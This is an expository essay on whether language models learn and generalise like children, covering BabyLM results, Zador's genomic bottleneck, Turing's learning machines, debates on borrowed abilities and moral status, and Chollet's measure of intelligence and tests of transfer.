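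Language models can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and they learn most of it from the first 10 million. They do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. For example, children learn that to turn "the boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, they must move "can", which belongs to the main clause, and not "is", which comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that small models trained on 10 million words barely beat chance on such questions, and that training on 50 million did not help.

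Linguists care about this result because Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the rules of grammar unless they are born with constraints specific to language. Some researchers think language models have refuted him, since the models have no such constraints. Bazin and colleagues reply that models reach human-level grammar only with inhuman amounts of data, so they neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument. Wilcox et al. (2025), who include organisers of the competition, are more positive. They think BabyLM has shown that a human-scale dataset is enough for robust generalizations about language, but not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's. The two groups differ mostly in emphasis and in how much weight they give the rare constructions.

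Language models are general in large part because of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, without any change to the parameters. In 2025 the organisers of the BabyLM competition considered testing this ability but dropped the idea, because models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the circuits involved form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A five-year-old who has heard a hundredth of that can learn a new board game from an explanation. With current training methods, then, a model trained on about as much language as a child hears can judge grammar fairly well but is not a general learner.

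The latest results are consistent with this. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists the public scores in the 10-million-word track as of 8 September 2026. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%, ten leading entries scored 36% to 41%. On a test of tracking objects as they move from place to place, they scored 17% to 29%. The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an AI research system that read the literature, designed the methods, and ran and analysed the experiments itself.

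Some of the recent progress comes from better training text. For *Qwenfant* (2026), which ranked first in the competition's new multilingual track at the time of submission, a much larger model summarized the English training text and translated it into Dutch and Chinese. The small model stayed within its word limit, but the summaries drew on everything the large model was trained on. Schools also give children condensed versions of other people's work, so this method is closer to childhood learning than it may seem. A chemistry textbook gives a pupil in a few hundred pages what took thousands of people two centuries to find out. Two texts of the same length can therefore contain very different amounts of other people's work, a difference that a word count doesn't measure.

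### What a word count leaves out

Frank offers three explanations for why children need so much less language than models, and thinks that all three may be right. Evolution may have prepared their brains. Children also see, hear, touch and taste the things that people talk about, while a model trained on text has to learn what a cup is from sentences about cups. And much of what children hear comes from conversations they join, often in simplified sentences about whatever is in front of them. Frank also warns that part of the gap may come from the tests, because psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of support while engineers give models hard ones.

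BabyLM offers a partial test of the explanation from conversation. If simplified speech is especially easy to learn from, models trained on it should do better, but they don't consistently do so. In one comparison that Bazin and colleagues describe, two models of the same design got the same grammar score after training on 4.3 million words each, one from conversations with children and the other from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models are different kinds of learner.

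A transcript of a parent talking to a child is a poor record of the conversation. It leaves out what the parent was pointing at, the child's puzzled face, and the parent's decision to say it again more slowly. Some children also get little speech addressed to them. The Tsimane of Bolivia, for example, talk very little to their young children, who still learn the language.

The way a child gets its input is harder to imitate. A toddler points, asks "what's that?" and complains when the answer makes no sense, whereas a model in pretraining receives whatever text comes next. In 2025 BabyLM added a track in which the small model could write text and get a response from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and the larger model marked the continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. Reinforcement learning then made continuations with high marks more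 probable. Scores were generally higher in the track without a larger model to respond, even though this kind of training seems closer to childhood than reading subtitles does. Perhaps numerical marks are a bad substitute for conversation. The small model also still did not choose what to learn about.

### Evolution as pretraining

Many people explain the data gap between children and language models by saying that evolution did the pretraining for us. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) makes a careful version of this argument in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. He describes an outer loop, in which natural selection changes the genome over many generations, and an inner loop, in which each animal learns during its own life. An artificial network that starts with random parameters has to do the work of both loops in training, so comparing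 its training with a childhood alone is misleading.

The outer loop certainly produces abilities. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse reared by a foster mother of another species still digs the burrow of its biological parents. But each generation can inherit only what fits into its genes, which is not very much. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and the arithmetic behind it is short:

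- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the whole genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections.
- Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits.
- A complete wiring list would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, around 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

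The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list all of the roughly 7,000 connections between its 302 neurons. The human genome is too small to list every connection in our brains, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size.

Children cannot inherit anything like the contents of a pretraining collection, and nobody is born knowing vocabulary or chemistry. Even if each of 10 trillion tokens carried only one bit of new information, the total would be more than 1,600 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to hold the instructions for building the body.

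The genome's small size does not settle how much it helps children learn, because a small amount of information can save an enormous amount of learning. Zador's example of a short rule with interesting results is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. The comparison with pretraining also depends on whether "pretraining" means the data evolution used or the information it passed on. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals, far more than any text collection, but passed on less than a gigabyte. That information functions more like the engineers' design of a network than like the trillions of tokens used to train it. Treating the genome as a hidden store of training data is therefore the wrong way to explain why children need less data than language models, though children may still have a far better design.

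Zador and three colleagues later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000 parameters, represented the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to the resulting connection strengths, used the small one to generate a new large network, and repeated the cycle.

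A large network generated in this way recognised 94% of digits before it had any training of its own, compared with 10% for random parameters and about 98% after full training. So a skill can pass through a bottleneck that compresses the network 322-fold. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that strict compression need not harm performance in networks that process sequences.

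But the data gap is about how fast children learn new things, and the results on learning speed were mixed. In a harder task with colour photographs, the compressed networks started well ahead but learned no faster than ordinary ones. Networks that inherited the digit network were slightly slower to learn to recognise clothes. Inheriting the early layers of the photograph network helped with house numbers, and helped more than copying those layers without compression. This last result gives some support to Zador's suggestion that the bottleneck might favour general rules over specific ones. Nobody has yet shown the effect on the scale that a child's learning would require.

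### A learner or a library?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans think that comparing models with children rests on a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they argue that a large model is a new way for people to use what other people know, and they group it with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On his blog, Shalizi (CRS, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas get from one mind to another, and calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

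Farrell and colleagues also compare language models to markets. The price of copper condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. Most of the detail is lost, but people can act on the price without understanding mining. Similarly, a model condenses a huge body of text into something people can query and rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues think people see the chatbot as an agent for the same reason they talk about what "the market" wants.

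They contrast this with what people and other animals do. An agent perceives and acts on a changing world, builds new models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. Without individuals who can do this, there would be nothing new to pass on through culture. They allow that an artificial system might do it one day, but say that large models are fundamentally different and that scaling them up won't change this. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay from the same collaboration, calls it a category error to see large models as on their way to becoming self-motivated agents.

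The view that models get most of what they know from people has held up well. It also explains their wide range, since they learn from a written record of nearly everything people do. The claim that models are *only* such a technology looks much weaker than it did in early 2025. Inside a harness, a model acts, sees the result and changes its plan. Training with a verifier rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble anything in the text. GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a player has to discover the rules by trying things, which library catalogues and markets cannot do. The view is stronger on goals, since people still supply nearly all of the models' goals.

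A schoolteacher transmits culture and is also an agent, so showing that a language model transmits culture doesn't show that it can't be an agent.

### Copying and inventing

In 2023 Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the contrast. They asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Most of the children and nearly all the adults picked the teapot. The models were better at saying which objects usually go together than at finding the new use. The researchers also discussed a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. Young children worked out its rule by trying blocks, while models that received the evidence as text struggled. They concluded that models were good at imitation and children were better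 at innovation.

These results are dated. The experiment tested early models, and the best of them was already well ahead of the worst at finding new uses for objects. Repeating the teapot question today would prove little, because the paper is on the web and a model may have been trained on the answer. The experiment is still useful for its distinction between what usually goes with an object and what the object can do, which applies equally well to new objects that nobody has written about.

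### Agents that learn from agents

People learn skills by watching others, and artificial agents can too. In a 2023 study, Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind placed agents in a simulated three-dimensional world where they had to visit several goals in the right order. An expert that knew the order was present only part of the time. The agents learned to follow the expert and then to complete the task without it, including in worlds they had not seen in training. The researchers called this cultural transmission, but the agents that learned from the expert did not go on to teach others.

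Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, added more generations and tested whether the skill would accumulate. Their strict standard required a chain of agents to beat a single agent that had as much experience in its lifetime as all the generations combined. The tasks were small. In one, agents guessed a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each right guess and losing one for each wrong guess. In another, they looked for a series of goals on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In a third, they had to find a short route between cities.

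Each new agent shared its environment with the best agent of the previous generation and could watch it. Nothing rewarded copying. The only reward was for doing the task, so the agent had to learn for itself when copying was worthwhile. The chance of seeing the older agent fell steadily from one trial to the next. With *K* trials numbered from 0, the chance in trial *k* was

1 − *k* / (*K* − 1)

so with five trials it was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and finally zero. The help fades, as a good tutor's does.

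The chains beat the single agents on all three tasks. Agents that learned within a lifetime without changing their parameters first had to be trained to learn from others, using a demonstrator that knew the answers but made mistakes. If the demonstrator was too random, agents did not learn to do this. If it was too accurate, they relied on it and stopped exploring, and later generations improved less. The students who inherited a written theory in the wheel experiment had a similar problem. On the digit task, agents trained with a moderately unreliable demonstrator eventually outperformed it.

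In a second version, each generation trained from new random parameters. On the digit task, the second generation outperformed a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations. Part of this advantage came from the fresh start rather than from culture, because an agent that trains for a long time tends to settle early on a mediocre strategy. Cook and colleagues tested this explanation by resetting some layers of a single agent's network during training. The resets helped, but combining them with learning from predecessors helped more than either alone.

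These agents therefore add something to what they receive, as Farrell and colleagues say culture requires of individuals. But their worlds are tiny, and people wrote the rewards and set the schedule for withdrawing help. In the main experiments, people also had the program pick the best agent of each generation for the next to copy, whereas human children have to work out whom to copy. Even in these tiny worlds, improvement on the route task slowed after the second generation when each agent started from new parameters.

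## Whether borrowed abilities count as one's own

Nearly everyone who can do long division learned it from someone else, and nobody concludes that they can't really divide. Defenders of AI apply the same reasoning to machines. This parity argument runs as follows.

1. If an ability that comes from other people is not one's own, then educated people have almost no abilities of their own.
2. Educated people do have abilities of their own.
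3. So an ability can come from other people and still be one's own.
4. So the fact that a machine's ability came from people does not, by itself, show that the machine lacks it.

The last step assumes that the same rule applies to machines and people, so a critic has to name some other difference between them. The conclusion is modest and doesn't imply, for example, that a tape recorder can sing, even though it gets its songs from people as a human singer does.

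The contrast between people and machines would disappear even if someone rejected the second step and said that educated people merely borrow their culture's knowledge. Both people and machines would then lack abilities of their own.

Calling an ability "one's own" can also mean either having it or deserving the credit for it. A pupil who can prove Pythagoras's theorem has the ability, although someone else deserves the credit for discovering it. Roitblat's example of a runner who rides in a car for most of a marathon is about credit. Generality concerns what a system can do, so a model could be general even if people deserved all the credit for its abilities.

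### Turing's pupil

Turing gave an early version of the argument in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, a computer he had designed but that had not yet been built. He granted that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail. But he imagined a machine that could modify its own instructions until they had changed beyond recognition and it was getting its results in a better way than anyone had planned. He compared it to a pupil who had learned much from his master "but had added much more by his own work", and said that one would have to call this intelligence.

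He ended the lecture by asking for "fair play" for machines. Mathematicians go through a long training, which he thought was rather like putting instructions into a computer. Since nobody adds very much to human knowledge, he saw no reason to expect more of a machine.

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its creator's. He replied that this was like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results unless he had actually communicated them to the pupil. Turing also wrote that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that people need to spend about their first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, so it would be unfair to compare a machine straight from the factory with a university graduate. He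 thought a wolf born with a human cortex would probably gain nothing from it unless it lived among other wolves that could already talk.

The comparison is now partly unfair to graduates, because a language model has read far more than any of them. But his remark about the teacher still provides a useful standard for dividing the credit, which is whether the teacher communicated the result.

One of Turing's own experiments fails this standard. The report describes a machine, worked out on paper, that followed a table saying what to do in each situation. Some entries were blank, and when the machine reached a blank, it made a temporary entry at random. A "pain" signal erased all the temporary entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing turned a machine of this kind into a universal computer, one that can run any program. To do so, he first watched thousands of its moves until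 he had reconstructed its table. He then worked out which entries he wanted, and punished or rewarded the machine until it had them. By his own standard the result was his, since he had communicated the whole design through these signals. He found the method disappointing because it was so unlike teaching a child.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it.

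The same limit applies to reinforcement learning with a verifier. When DeepSeek's model made 16 attempts at a problem, the right-or-wrong marks carried at most 16 bits of information. Spelling out a page of reasoning takes a thousand bits or more, so the reasoning could not have come from the verifier. Pretraining is different because trillions of tokens of text can convey almost anything. By Turing's standard, then, a model deserves credit for a solution it found by trial and error, but not for one it read.

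### His answer to Lovelace

Turing's 1950 paper also answers Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. One version of this objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that people cannot be certain their own original work was not "simply the growth of the seed planted in [them] by teaching". Another version is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines frequently surprised him, because he made hasty guesses about what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also sees everything that follows from it. He added that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

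In a BBC talk the following year, Turing compared the programmer to a gardener, who can plant a seed without knowing how it germinates. If a program did something interesting that he had not anticipated, he was inclined to say the machine had originated it.

Surprise is a weak test, though. A pocket calculator surprises anyone who has not done the sum, and we don't usually say that it originated the answer. Turing anticipated the objection that the surprise comes from a creative act by the observer, and replied that this is equally true when a person or a book surprises us. He was right, but that only means we can't use surprise to determine where an idea came from. His question about what the teacher communicated is a better test, because it concerns the content of the result instead of the reaction to it.

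### Nobody taught humanity

Every chain of teachers must start with people who had no teacher. Humanity as a whole invented language, farming and mathematics without outside instruction, and no AI system has done anything comparable. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who stresses this capacity for autonomous learning, considers letting a language model think for a while about what is true and then training it on its own conclusions. He says this might work a little, but he expects the training to lock in the model's mistakes, which would lead to further mistakes and eventually make the model worse. Human mathematicians, by contrast, built up their subject from scratch without any program to check their proofs.

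This is a real difference, and the comparison with a pupil hides it. Deaf children in Managua created a language that none of their teachers knew, which gives some idea of how quickly people can start something new. But no single person has passed Byrnes's test. If general intelligence required having had no outside teacher, no living mathematician would have it. Turing drew this conclusion in his 1948 report, where he described the search for new techniques as the work of the human community as a whole.

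A fairer comparison would therefore be between a group of people and a group of models. It would need many models with lasting memories, able to criticise each other's work over a long period. Byrnes's prediction concerns a single model that learns from its own conclusions, and a group might catch mistakes that one model misses. But it might not, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas people differ in what they know and doubt. Sealing a community of models off from people would directly test whether the group catches its own mistakes. The chains of agents that Cook and colleagues trained are only a very small step towards such a test.

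Even that comparison would not be quite equal, because a community of language models would start with the human record, which the first people didn't have. Byrnes can fairly say that humanity has shown it can begin a culture and that language models have not. But this is a much higher standard than being able to handle a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, and we don't apply it when we call a person intelligent.

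### Where the intelligence is

In 2017, François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, disagreed about how much of human intelligence belongs to individuals while debating whether an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent than people. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that it could not. He wrote that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in civilization, which includes language, books, tools and other people. No brain has ever redesigned itself into something much cleverer, he added, and he expected the same to hold for a single machine.

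Yudkowsky replied that the brain also matters a great deal, as the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows. A chimpanzee living in a human household has access to civilization but can't make much use of it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home and coached her for years, and she learned to say about four words. Speech was a harsh test because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, but no other ape has learned to read books either.

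The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Chollet's examples show that a human brain achieves little without a culture, and Yudkowsky's show that a brain gains little from a culture it cannot use. Asking whether a person's intelligence lies mostly in the brain or the culture is therefore a bit like asking whether a field's area comes mostly from its length or its width.

If most human intelligence is in civilization, as Chollet holds, then a model's dependence on civilization is nothing unusual, which supports the parity argument. But the same view makes it harder to infer much about the model itself from the range of things it can do, since its training text could account for much of that range. The same caution applies when judging an educated person by the range of things they can do.

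### Designers and natural selection

A teacher mostly passes on content, while an engineer also chooses what counts as success and supplies part of the representation, which looks like a much deeper kind of control. One answer is that people did not choose their own basic goals or design their own brains either.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a view of this sort about meaning in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A shopping list has it, for example, because it is about milk. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have this property in their own right, while artefacts get it only from the people who make and use them.

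Dennett started with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. The machine goes into a certain state whenever it accepts a coin, and we can take that state to mean "this is a quarter". Panama had a coin, the quarter-balboa, with the same size, weight and metal. If someone moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, the same state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the state's meaning depends on what people use the machine for.

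Dennett then imagined a person who plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 to see the 25th century. To protect the capsule, this person builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. The robot has to set some goals of its own, and some of them might turn out to be bad for the sleeper. Dennett argued that anyone who says such a robot has only borrowed goals and meanings must say the same about people. In Richard Dawkins's phrase, organisms are "survival machines" for their genes, so our purposes derive from natural selection just as the robot's derive from its builder. He thought our thoughts were no less real for this, and that no deeper kind of meaning existed for anyone to have.

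In *Postscript, 1994*, a later note on the essay, Dennett (1994) wrote that he was dumbfounded when philosophers dismissed the idea as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontroversial. He was right about the biology of bodies, but it doesn't directly follow that the meaning of a thought comes from evolution, which is what philosophers dispute.

Nanay (2006) argues in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* that natural selection does not explain a mind the way a programmer explains a program. A programmer's plan is enough to explain what a program is for. Selection may not explain even part of why an organism has a trait, because on one view it only removes the less successful variants, while mutation and inheritance produce the survivors' traits. Other philosophers of biology reject that view, so Nanay adds an argument that does not depend on it.

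One explanation of why your heart is for pumping blood is that selection favoured ancestors whose hearts pumped blood. This assumes that your heart and theirs are the same kind of organ. Shape can't make them the same kind, because a fish's heart is built differently from ours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent can't either, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share it but are different kinds of organ. A shared function could, but function is what we were trying to explain.

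Nanay concludes that a computer's meanings are derived in a sense that ours are not. He stresses that this does not show that computers cannot think, and says that anyone comparing them with minds has to study how actual systems work.

That study weakens his contrast for trained networks. The contrast relies on a designer whose plan explains what each program does, but nobody planned most of what a large network contains, just as Kharagorgiev didn't design his network's detectors. In 1950 Turing compared building a learning machine to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. A trained network therefore falls somewhere between a corkscrew, which someone designed for a purpose, and a heart, which nobody designed.

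Models and people still differ in how they get their goals. Developers choose a model's goals with a purpose in mind and can retrain the model if they don't like the result, whereas evolution has no purposes and cannot alter a living person's appetites. This difference matters a good deal for whose interests a model serves, but less for its generality, unless generality includes the ability to find problems worth solving, as Roitblat thinks it does.

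### Support that is still needed

A critic can accept the parity argument and still object that machines continue to need people, whereas a pupil eventually carries on without teachers.

Turing's 1948 report distinguishes between having been shaped by others and needing their help now. Turing called any outside influence on a machine "interference" and wrote that people receive it almost constantly. Someone who shuts out distractions to concentrate comes close to being a machine without interference, but what they do in that time depends largely on the interference they received earlier.

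A trained model has something of the same independence. Once training ends, it no longer needs the text, and engineers can run it on a machine with no connection to the web. In this respect pretraining is more like schooling than a crutch. But the model can't keep new knowledge in its parameters until people train it again, so it goes out of date unless they do. Notes in a memory folder help only as long as the harness supplies them. A university graduate, by contrast, can go on learning for fifty years. This difference bears more directly on generality than the other differences between models and educated people in this section.

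Someone can have an ability even if they always need support to use it. A surgeon can't operate without an anaesthetist, a sterile room and instruments that other people made, but the surgical skill is still hers. One way to find out what the support contributes to a task is to give the same support to someone else. If a hospital porter with the same room and instruments can't remove an appendix, the room and instruments alone don't explain the surgeon's success. Similarly, if any model can succeed in a particular harness, the success probably comes from the harness. If a strong model succeeds in it and a weak one fails, the difference comes from the model, even though neither might manage without the harness.

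### Origin and moral status

The same question about origin comes up in ethics. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that people can wrong it and not just damage it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed that two beings have the same moral status if they function the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in how they came into existence. They pointed out that people already accept this for human beings. A child conceived in a laboratory matters as much as any other, and few people now argue that bloodline or caste determines a person's worth.

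Turing had made a similar comparison in 1950, in reply to the objection that only God can give a creature a soul. Turing suggested that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power than having children does. In both cases people would be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates".

The principle applies only to beings that have the same experience, so it doesn't tell us whether any machine has experience. A language model's origin makes that harder to judge. When a child who has never read about pain cries and holds her knee, we have good reason to think it hurts. A language model has learned from millions of human descriptions of pain and could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. So a being's origin can affect the evidence about its status even if it doesn't affect the status itself.

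Some philosophers object more fundamentally that what a state means depends on its history, as it did for the drinks machine. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact copy of him. He held that this "Swampman" would have no thoughts, because its words and brain states had never had any connection with the things they seemed to be about. If he was right, two physically identical beings could have different minds because of their pasts, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle would not apply to them. Someone who accepts this about thoughts may still find it hard to believe that Swampman would feel no pain from a broken leg.

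People might also claim that a machine owes its existence to its makers, who may therefore treat it as they like. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) discusses an imaginary couple who have a child only on condition that they may painlessly kill him at the age of nine. Killing him is plainly wrong, even though he has nine good years and would not otherwise have existed. Schwitzgebel and Garza think makers owe the beings they create more than they owe strangers, just as parents owe more to their children. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle allows for this, because parents have special duties to their own children without thinking that other people's children matter less.

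### What is left for evidence

The parity argument is only about where abilities come from, so it applies equally to a model that could only paraphrase its training text and to one that could found a new science. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether people had already communicated the answers, and whether the model can go on to learn things that nobody prepared for it.

The first of these is often easy to check with a human pupil, since the teacher can remember what she taught. With a language model, even a careful search of the training text could miss a solution that someone wrote in different words or for a different problem, so the safest evidence comes from tasks created after training ended.

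## What a fair test of transfer would need

Transfer means using what was learned on some tasks to succeed at a different kind of task. A task can be new to a machine and still be of a kind its builders prepared it for. A chess program constantly reaches positions that have never occurred before, but its programmers knew it would play chess and wrote a search that works for any position. Testing a system on tasks created after its training ended therefore prevents it from copying answers, but success on those tasks doesn't establish transfer.

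### New to the system, new to its developers

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines system-centric generalization as the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalization is stricter because the situations must also be new to the system's developers. In the 1960s, for example, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles from an intelligence test. Its programmer knew what kind of puzzle to expect, worked out a general solution himself and wrote it as code, so the test in effect measured his ability rather than the program's.

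Chollet also ranks generalization by how far it extends.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its design already covers completely | Playing noughts and crosses by checking every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | A whole category of related tasks, including situations its developers could not foresee | Walking into any kitchen and making a cup of coffee |
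| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Human beings |

In 2019, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level of generalization, and many tests could not have detected it. Some tested a system on new levels of a game it had practiced, but its developers had the program that generated the levels, so these tests measured only local generalization. He suggested that an independent arbiter write variants of the game and hide them from the developers. A system that had mastered the video game Dota 2 might have to learn a rival game such as League of Legends, and its score would depend on how much practice it needed to reach a set standard. OpenAI Five's record at Dota 2 shows why such a test is needed. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but when the public got access, ordinary players found ways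 to beat it reliably within days.

### Skill relative to help

Developers can "buy" skill at a known task, in Chollet's word, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at unfamiliar tasks. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × *D* / (*P* + *E*)]

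Value is how much we care about the task. The other three quantities are fractions of the shortest program that would do the task well enough:

- *P*, for priors, is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies.
- *E*, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again.
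- *D*, for difficulty, is the share still missing after combining the initial state with the simplest rule that would have been perfect in practice.

Suppose the practice examples are two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". "Greater than zero" is about the simplest rule that fits them. If the test includes −0.1 and the right label is "true", that rule gives the wrong answer, while a longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gives the right answer. A task is difficult in this sense when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples fails on the test.

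Suppose two systems learn the same board game and each wins 80% of its matches. The shortest program that plays at this level is 1,000 bits long, and the value of the task is 1.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant information at the start | 900 bits, *P* = 0.9 | 200 bits, *P* = 0.2 |
| Relevant information from practice | 100 bits, *E* = 0.1 | 800 bits, *E* = 0.8 |
| Still missing after the simplest lesson | 50 bits, *D* = 0.05 | 400 bits, *D* = 0.4 |
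| Intelligence on this task | 0.8 × 0.05 / 1 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.4 / 1 = 0.32 |

System B scores eight times as high as A, although the two play equally well. Both received 1,000 bits of help in total, so the difference comes entirely from *D*. Engineers had built most of the solution into A, which left little for it to work out. If B had needed twice as much practice, *E* would have been 1.6 and B's score about 0.18. A program with the complete solution built in would score zero however well it played.

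Under this definition, priors include everything a language model gained from pretraining and everything a person learned at school, but they count only if they are relevant to the task. Ten trillion tokens of text unrelated to the task hardly lower a model's score.

### What is wrong with the measure

Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, identifies two serious problems with the mathematics. The first is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts lengths by at most a constant, which is usually harmless, but this formula uses ratios, which a large constant can distort. If 1 bit in 100 is missing, *D* is 1/100. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, *D* becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. A sensible choice of language would avoid anything so extreme, but no choice solves the second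 problem. No program can compute these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error, so nobody can calculate the true score of a real system. Chollet accepted that measuring priors in full was impractical and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar priors, which people and language models do not.

Other critics object to making learning speed the main criterion. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model with frozen parameters that reliably answers questions in some field but can no longer learn. The paper counts the model as intelligent in that field and treats learning speed as a separate dimension. This seems right for generality, which covers both what a system can do and what it can learn to do. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that efficiency varies a lot along the learning curve.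 One player may be ahead after ten games and another after a hundred, so the ranking can depend on when the tester stops.

A test of transfer may also measure the wrong thing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) defends the approach by arguing that high scores on familiar tasks can conceal a failure to transfer, but warns that a benchmark made of one kind of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. Chollet conceded in 2019 that nobody had yet shown that success on his ARC puzzles predicted success at anything else. His definition is therefore much more useful as a list of what to control for than as a numerical score.

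### Right answers and how a system reached them

Roitblat objects more generally that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer on any benchmark is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if a general intelligence would pass the test, a system that passes may have done so some other way. The philosopher Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table.

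When a person is good at one task, we usually infer that they have broader abilities, and Chollet explains why this works. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other tasks. But engineers can build a machine that plays chess and does nothing else, so we can't make the same inference from a machine's skill.

Roitblat describes how a machine might pass ARC without reasoning. A program would generate all the grid patterns that fit the constraints, people would label each one with the changes it could illustrate, and the model would only report the labels. Labelling every pattern is impossible, because a three-by-three grid in ten colours already has a billion patterns, which would take one person more than 30 years at one second each, and ARC grids can be 30 by 30. People could label a sample, but the model would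 then have to extend the labels to puzzles that nobody labelled, which already takes some generalization. People can still prepare a system for the most common rules, so hidden puzzles need new rules as well as new grids.

The inference is a fallacy only in deductive logic. Scientists routinely infer causes from effects by designing tests in which rival causes would have different effects. Suppose a system has either a general method or memorised answers. If both kinds of system would pass a published test 90% of the time, a pass is no evidence for either. But if the general system would also pass a hidden test 90% of the time and the memoriser only 1%, passing that test multiplies the odds in favour of the general method by 90. Ruling out other narrow methods requires other controls.

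| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Memorised answers | A narrow method for that type of task |
| Removing an aid | Dependence on that aid | How the rest of the system works |
| Changing names, colours or setting | Reliance on familiar wording | Reliance on a familiar underlying structure |
| Inspecting the working | Particular shortcuts | Whether written steps match the real computation |

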